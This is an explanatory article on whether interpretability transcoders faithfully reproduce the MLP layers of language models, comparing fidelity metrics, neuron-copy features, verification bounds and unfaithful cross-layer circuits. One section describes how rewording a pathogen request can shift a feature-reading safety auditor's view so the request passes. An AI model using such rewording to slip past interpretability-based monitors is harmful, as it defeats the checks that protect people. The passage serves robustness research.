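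- Jacobian similarity compares how the two layers respond to small changes in their input. It treats each Jacobian as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

Three invented transcoders for the "green tea" MLP show how much these can differ. Each has one active feature and no biases. The MLP input is $(0.2, 1.4)$ and the correct output is $(6, -6)$. The table gives the reconstruction error as a fraction of the output's squared length, since there is only one input.

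| Transcoder | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Output | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Jacobian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, 1.5)$ | $(2, -2)$ | $(4.6, -4.6)$ | 5% | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| B | $(1, 2)$ | $(4.33, -1.67)$ | $(13, -5)$ | 69% | 0 | 0.91 |
| C | $(15, 0)$ | $(2, -2)$ | $(6, -6)$ | 0% | 0 | 0.45 |

All three models predict "cup", so next-token agreement does not distinguish them. Transcoder B has by far the largest reconstruction error, but the error lies along the final stream vector, so the last normalisation cancels it. Transcoder C scores perfectly on every measure except the Jacobian. It does not use the second coordinate, which affects the real neuron most. If the first coordinate changes from 0.2 to −0.2, the MLP's output only falls to $(5.2, -5.2)$, while C's falls to zero.

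Trained models show similar gaps. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), training transcoders without a term that helps their outputs work with later layers kept the reconstruction error very low but raised the KL divergence. The effect was strongest when transcoders replaced the model's last few layers.

The training objective also affects which method looks best. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of their 67-million-parameter model at once, either with transcoders or with the subcomponents of their weight decomposition, VPD. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the prediction loss less than the transcoders did, however they counted the parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When they trained both on the same range of objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. The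 transcoders, however, did well mainly on the objective they were trained on, while VPD was less sensitive to the choice of objective.

Some recent figures for language models look far better than 50%. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used transcoders for every MLP layer of four Qwen-3 models to study how AI agents store and retrieve facts:

| Model | Next-token agreement | KL divergence |
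|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

These numbers are not evidence that transcoders have nearly closed the gap. Mao and colleagues measured a single position per prompt, directly after a fixed opening such as `{"event": "`. In one of the three tasks, the model had to choose between four commands at that position. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, excluded easy predictions. Mao and colleagues also define their replacement model with error terms and do not specify whether they removed these for the fidelity test. If the terms were left in, close agreement would not show that the transcoders are faithful to the original model.

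### Transcoder features that copy neurons

People train transcoders because neurons are hard to label. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied how much transcoders add beyond what the neurons already provide, and found that many of the transcoders' most active features are near-copies of single neurons.

To compare the two, they first needed an encoder vector for a gated neuron, which has two sets of input weights, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. Write $g$ and $p$ for the two numbers these produce. When the neuron is strongly active, $g$ is usually positive and large, so the activation function has little effect and the neuron's value is roughly $g\,p$. The gradient of this product is

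$$p\, w_{\text{gate}} + g\, w_{\text{up}}$$

If $g$ and $p$ are about equally large, the gradient points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ for positive $p$ and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ for negative $p$, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron.

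They examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Neuron features often made up more than half of all feature activations in late layers, although they were a small part of most dictionaries. The share depends on the model and on which layers count as late. Averaged over the second half of each model, it ranged from 14% to 59% and was above half for 7 of the 13. It reached 82.8% two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, with the looser threshold. The share was usually lower in early layers. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, it was 22% in the first half of the model and 53% in the second.

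The neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoders' Jacobian similarity. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone scored about 0.3, the same as the whole transcoder, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Part of the shortfall from 1 is unavoidable, because a transcoder with about 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most about 50. But the model's own neurons, limited to the same number per token, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models tested, and came close to the best possible score at that rank.

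If a feature reflects something in the model, it should also turn up again when someone retrains the transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for the same layer, which has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units after splitting by sign:

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
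| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of features that reappeared, and about half or more of those were neuron features. Many of the remaining features had barely learned anything. Their encoder vectors still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while those of the neuron features had almost no similarity to theirs.

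Both results come from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active per token. The results differ for JumpReLU transcoders, the type used in most of the 13 open-source releases. One JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 that reappeared in the second run, but only 13,000 neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for this large stable group, which weakens their broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP.

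A related experiment shows that low reconstruction error doesn't require finding the original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated MLPs to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. A copy of the same size reproduced 72.6% of the original neurons. A copy with an eighth as many neurons reproduced only 0.9% of the originals but still explained about 85% of the variance in the output.

### Pruned neurons against transcoders

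If so many features are copies, one could skip the transcoder and keep only the most active neurons at each token. Without any correction, the reconstruction error on Gemma 3 4B was larger than the variance of the MLP's output, so predicting the average output would have been better. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to adjust the pruned output. With this correction, the KL divergence was lower than the transcoders' across models, but the reconstruction error was still higher.

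Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because their linear maps were trained with a KL term, while transcoders usually train on reconstruction and sparsity alone. Bushnaq and colleagues' results show how much such a difference in training can matter. When Shabalin and Piotrowski also added a trained linear shortcut from the layer's input to its output, the neurons beat the transcoders on reconstruction as well. However, the shortcut is a dense matrix, so some of the computation then bypasses the units people would read.

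Other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Better method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting one of 113 concepts with a single unit | Neurons | Ahead on average in all eight models |
| Finding a unit for a specific word pair, such as "social security" | Transcoders | 75.6% of 1,500 pairs, against 0% for neurons, on Gemma 3 4B |
| Telling units apart by texts from their whole activation range | Transcoders | Clearly ahead |
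| Replacement score with 10 to 100 active units per token | Depends on the transcoder | Google's Gemma Scope transcoders beat neurons; others did not |

Transcoders have their clearest advantage on the word pairs. A pair such as "social security" is rare enough that no neuron in a dense model of this size specialises in it, but a transcoder with 262,000 features can have one for it. The advantage also depends on training. On Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained to work at many sizes found 21.7% of the pairs, while an ordinary one found only 2.6%.

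Transcoders can also combine neurons into features that are easier to interpret. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", one to colour words in general, and one to words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". None of them is specific to "red". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders had features whose strongest activations were all on "red", and the decoder vectors of two of these were close to weighted sums of four neurons. This is only one example, but it fits the view that some concepts are spread over several neurons and that a transcoder can recombine them into single features.

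Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of addition is harder to interpret. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing these lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for that layer, 87 features write to the same directions. Removing all of them lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They regard the 24 as artefacts of training. But removing both groups lowered accuracy far more than the separate results would suggest, so the 24 may compensate when the other 63 are removed.

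The study covers mainly dense base models and English text, and it relies on automated judges. Its faithfulness test, the Jacobian, covers only small changes to the input, not the larger interventions that circuit tracing uses. It looks only briefly at two cross-layer transcoders, in which the features that wrote most to later layers tended to be the least like any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't match the original computation. Arora and colleagues' earlier finding that about 200 neurons suffice for subject-verb agreement also supports the study's main point.

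### Proving how large the gap can be

All the figures so far are averages over ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask what happens when someone rewords the input. They imagine an auditor who reads features to decide whether a request is dangerous. The original request activates features about cultivating a pathogen, but after a small change of wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request pass.

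They measured this by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a rewording. Their score is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. A score of 0.6 means that 15 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.33 means that 10 do. These are the results for transcoders, averaged over layers:

| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rephrased by a language model |
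|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Swapping in a single synonym typically changed two to six of the top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff also cite drops of 73% and 95%, but those are for the worst layer of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, which was much less stable than the GPT-2 transcoder.

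Testing rewordings one at a time can't rule out a worse one. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification, which proves a statement for every point in a set of inputs. They say that a transcoder is $\delta$-equivalent to its MLP on a set $\mathcal{H}$ if no coordinate of their outputs ever differs by more than $\delta$:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(n) - \mathrm{TC}(n) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } n \text{ in } \mathcal{H}$$

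The smallest such $\delta$ is too hard to compute, so they bound it from both sides. A search for bad inputs finds a difference that actually occurs, which gives a lower bound. A verification program proves that no input in the set produces a difference above some larger value, which gives an upper bound. For GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing difference is not just a result of loose proofs. The difference was generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders, which have the easier task of reproducing their own input.

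Each proof covers one layer. Ideally, $\mathcal{H}$ would contain the activations for every possible combination of synonyms, but verification programs can't yet track such a set through a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff instead ran sample rewordings and defined $\mathcal{H}$ as all the points between the resulting activations. A new rewording could produce activations outside $\mathcal{H}$, where the proof doesn't apply.

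They also tried training for verifiability, with a loss that penalises the largest possible difference over a whole set of inputs. They showed this mainly on a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2. The proved upper bound on the difference fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. But the explanation remained fragile. They tried to prove that the 20 strongest features on the original sentence would stay among the strongest under every change in the set, and could do so for only two or three.

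Part of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the single-synonym rewordings. A faithful replacement should change on those too. A dictionary synonym can also change the meaning of a sentence. The overlap scores alone can't show whether a replacement misrepresents a stable computation or accurately represents an unstable one, which is why Ladner and Althoff pair them with a bound on the difference in outputs. Even a small bound would not guarantee that an auditor sees everything, because a replacement with too few features may have none for the behaviour being audited.

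## Matching the outputs by different steps

A transcoder could match its MLP on every input and still compute the outputs in a different way. Sorting programs are a familiar example, since many different methods put a list in the same order. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and moves each to its place among the earlier ones. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next free place. On two short lists, the programs go through these states:

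| Start | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 2), then (1, 2, 3) | (1, 3, 2), then (1, 2, 3) |
| (2, 3, 1) | (2, 3, 1), then (1, 2, 3) | (1, 3, 2), then (1, 2, 3) |

The programs always return the same results, but their intermediate states differ on some inputs. Someone who tested only the list (3, 1, 2) would see no difference in either.

A description of a network is mechanistically faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this explanatory faithfulness and contrast it with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only equal outputs. They measure an explanation's faithfulness by how closely its activations match the network's at each layer, over a given distribution of inputs.

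Transcoders face a similar test, because each must predict what its MLP adds to the residual stream. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that this greatly limits how far a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the MLP's. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. But an MLP performs many operations at once, and the test checks only their combined result.

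Two programs can do very different work within one step. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) gives the example of a program that has to find an answer using 63 yes-or-no values arranged as a tree. It can follow one path through the tree and read six of the values, or it can read all 63 and search a table with $2^{63}$ rows. If the whole search counts as one step, both versions have the same states before and after it. Blass and colleagues would then call them the same algorithm, unless the description also records the work done within the step, which is what people want to read in a transcoder.

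### A feature for a single data point

Olah showed how a transcoder can go wrong within one layer. His toy network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two ReLU neurons:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i|$$

In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learned almost exactly the network's own neurons. Olah then replaced 5% of the inputs with the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The new transcoder learned an additional feature, which contributes

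$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This feature activates on $p$ and writes $p$. The network treats $p$ like any other input, so it has no such feature. The transcoder's features for the first three coordinates also changed, so that they no longer activated on $p$.

An invented version shows the consequences. Let the new feature be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and let the feature for the first coordinate be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, with similar ones for the second and third. For inputs without negative coordinates, this gives:

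| First three inputs | Network's output | Transcoder's output | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 |

The transcoder handles $p$ with one active feature where the network uses three neurons. It fails when exactly two of the three coordinates are active, but such inputs are rare if the data are sparse enough.

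A transcoder creates a feature like this only if its training data contains a repeated point and its training rewards sparsity, so that one active feature is penalized less than three. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether the feature appeared.

Language models probably memorise some texts, and a transcoder feature for one of those texts would be correct. But the transcoder alone isn't enough to tell whether the model has memorised a text or only the transcoder has.

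*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also shows that a method can have a low reconstruction error and still find inaccurate features. It tests interpretability methods on a model whose true features are known. A transcoder reached a normalised error of 0.01, but its output directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

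### Matching the Jacobian

Although the invented transcoder gives the right output at $p$, it responds wrongly to small changes there. For the first three coordinates, the two Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising $x_1$ raises one output of the network but three outputs of the transcoder. Olah therefore proposed adding a penalty for the difference to the transcoder's training loss:

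$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

In the example the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry, while the reconstruction error at $p$ is zero.

The Jacobian is a natural thing to compare because reordering or rescaling the neurons in a ReLU layer changes the weights but not the Jacobian. The layer's Jacobian is the sum of $u_k w_k^\top$ over the active neurons, where $w_k$ holds a neuron's input weights and $u_k$ is its output direction. Computing whole Jacobians during training would take an enormous amount of computation, so Olah multiplied their difference by a random vector $v$ and penalised the squared length of the result. On average, this equals the full penalty up to a constant factor. For example, if $v$ has three entries, each randomly 1 or −1, the squared length might be 12 for two of the eight possible vectors and 4 for the other six. The average is then 6, which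 is the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

With this penalty, the feature for $p$ disappeared from Olah's transcoder, though the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder can exploit the penalty by matching the slope with features that are barely active. For example, $0.01 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99.9)$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 1$ but adds only 0.001 to the output. Its activation is 0.1, so a sparsity penalty proportional to activation is small. A similar problem in research on adversarial attacks is called gradient masking. Olah found that a tanh penalty, like the one used for cross-layer transcoders, helps, and suggested also penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

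A perfect match may not be desirable. Suppose a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for it and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A good transcoder should reproduce the large one and can ignore the rest. Measured similarities, such as the 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B, are therefore harder to judge, because nobody knows what score a faithful transcoder should reach.

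Olah called these results very preliminary, and they cover only a toy network with one layer. In deeper networks, a replacement can also use the wrong number of steps.

### Two steps shown as one

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this with a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two statements is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

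$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1) \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which checks whether both pairs differ:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

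For the input $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, $e$ and $h$ are 1, so $i = 1$. For $(1, -1, 1, 1)$, only $e$ is 1, so $i = 0$. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write all the intermediate and final values at once. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false. A circuit traced through this transcoder would therefore show $i$ coming directly from the inputs, although the network computes it from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

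Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition would not catch this error, because the activations after both layers are correct. An intervention that removes the connection between the layers would catch it, because the network's $i$ is then always 0, while the transcoder's account implies that nothing should change.

Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer's output, also reproduced everything perfectly, and the one for the second layer read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. It could instead have computed $i$ from the original inputs, which are still in the stream.

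### Why the penalty favours fewer steps

The one-step solution has a lower sparsity penalty. The first-layer features have to be active anyway to reproduce $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and letting them write to the second layer too adds almost nothing to the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues' tanh penalty grows with the length of a feature's joined decoder vectors. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and has a penalty of $\tanh(2) = 0.96$. If it writes equally strongly to a second layer, the joined vector becomes $\sqrt{2}$ times as long and the penalty rises only to $\tanh(2.83) = 0.99$. A separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.96.

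A shallow solution usually needs many extra features, but the penalty applies only to active features, so the extra ones don't add to it when they are inactive. In the toy network, the transcoder had more features per layer than there were inputs, so it had ample room for a lookup table. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible for a real language model, in which case a transcoder might have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

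They looked for signs of the same problem in two language models. For GPT-2 small, they trained both kinds of transcoder on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

Existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B were used to trace what contributed to the model's top prediction on several dozen prompts. With the ordinary transcoders, the total contribution grew steadily through the layers. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

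Both results fit the theory, but they are indirect evidence for it. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to represent a feature that persists through many layers only once, near the start, so even a faithful one should concentrate its features in early layers. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from different developers, who may have trained them differently in other ways. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features writing most to later layers are the least like neurons, but a feature that several layers really do compute together need not resemble any single neuron either.

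Ordinary transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder give different explanations of one of Gemma 2 2B's predictions. The model has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The ordinary transcoders show two groups of late features working together, one for forms of "sell" and one for present-tense verbs in lists. The cross-layer transcoder shows mostly direct connections from the first two layers and has no counterpart to the verb features. The ordinary transcoders therefore explain the prediction as general grammar with some memorisation added, while the cross-layer transcoder explains it as pure memorisation.

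The verb features seem to correspond to something in the model. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This shows that the model responds to these directions, but not that it normally relies on them to complete the real licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be right here, because nobody knows the true circuit.

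They suggest several changes to the training. They think the most promising is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, which makes the penalty for writing to ten layers about ten times the penalty for writing to one. Other suggestions include letting features write only to the next few layers and rewarding features whose activations follow those of the model's own neurons. They had not yet tested any of these systematically. A reader who had tried a version of the separate penalty on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

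### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

In the online discussion of the study, some readers questioned whether the missing step was a problem. One suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1 to see whether the transcoder's outputs would differ from the network's. This reader thought unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs. Lange found the test interesting but disagreed with this standard. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but the same description of the steps could not be right for both.

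Friedman, Lampinen and Chen (2024) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified version of a transformer can match the original on the training data but fail to match it on other kinds of data.

But testing new inputs may not reveal a missing step. One can write a one-step version of the XOR network by hand:

$$\begin{aligned} i = {} & \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3) \\ & {} + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a + c - d - 3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c + d - 3) \end{aligned}$$

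This formula matches the original network whenever all the inputs are between −1 and 1, which includes the 16 training inputs, because both reduce to $\mathrm{ReLU}(|a - b| + |c - d| - 3)$ in that range. They can differ outside it. For example, at $(1.5, -1.5, 0, 0)$, the original gives $i = 1$ and the one-step formula gives 0. The formula is an exact rewrite within that range, and it omits the same step as the trained transcoder.

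If the only goal is to predict a network's outputs, the value of an exact rewrite depends on which inputs it covers. A decision tree that equals a ReLU network on all inputs always predicts the network's output correctly, no matter how different its steps are. The linear map for a single prompt can't reliably predict outputs for other prompts, even though it uses the model's own attention weights and gates.

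Anyone who wants to know a network's steps has to check how each rewrite affects them. Turning neurons into attention heads keeps every neuron's activation. Merging $W_O$ and $W_V$ drops only the value vector. Path expansion changes the order of the calculation by writing the network's layer-by-layer additions as one flat sum. The shallow networks of Villani and Schoots change the steps most, merging all the layers of a deep network into the same few steps.

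In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose restructuring a model into simpler parts without changing its function. They argue that "architectural depth is an implementation choice", since one can often flatten several layers into one or expand one into several. They also want explanations to follow a model's internal computation. These aims can conflict, because a restructured XOR network may be simpler to describe but lack the intermediate values that the original computes.

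Requiring a rewrite to follow the network's original steps raises another problem, because a network may not have a single correct description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They found 85 subnetworks that each gave the right answers alone, and an average of 536 ways per subnetwork to assign logical operations to its neurons. They also tested two candidate algorithms by looking for places in the network where changing the activations had the same effect as changing the corresponding intermediate value in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions can rule out a wrong description, as they did for the cross-layer transcoder, but may leave several others.

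Blass and colleagues argue that no definition of "the same algorithm" suits every purpose. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of 17 and 5 starts by subtracting 5 repeatedly, going from 17 to 12, 7 and 2. The modern version divides 17 by 5 and gets the remainder 2 in one step. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, so merging steps doesn't always create a new algorithm. But many small changes can add up to a large one. Blass and colleagues describe a series of programs, each barely different from the last, that starts with one that follows a single path through a tree and ends with one that searches a huge table. A chain of exact rewrites could likewise start with the network's own steps and end with a lookup table, with no obvious point at which the mechanism changed.

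*Causal Abstraction* (2023) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, with the right measure depending on the situation. The one-step form is enough to predict the XOR network's answers for inputs between −1 and 1, but predicting what happens after someone edits or removes $e$ requires a description that includes $e$.
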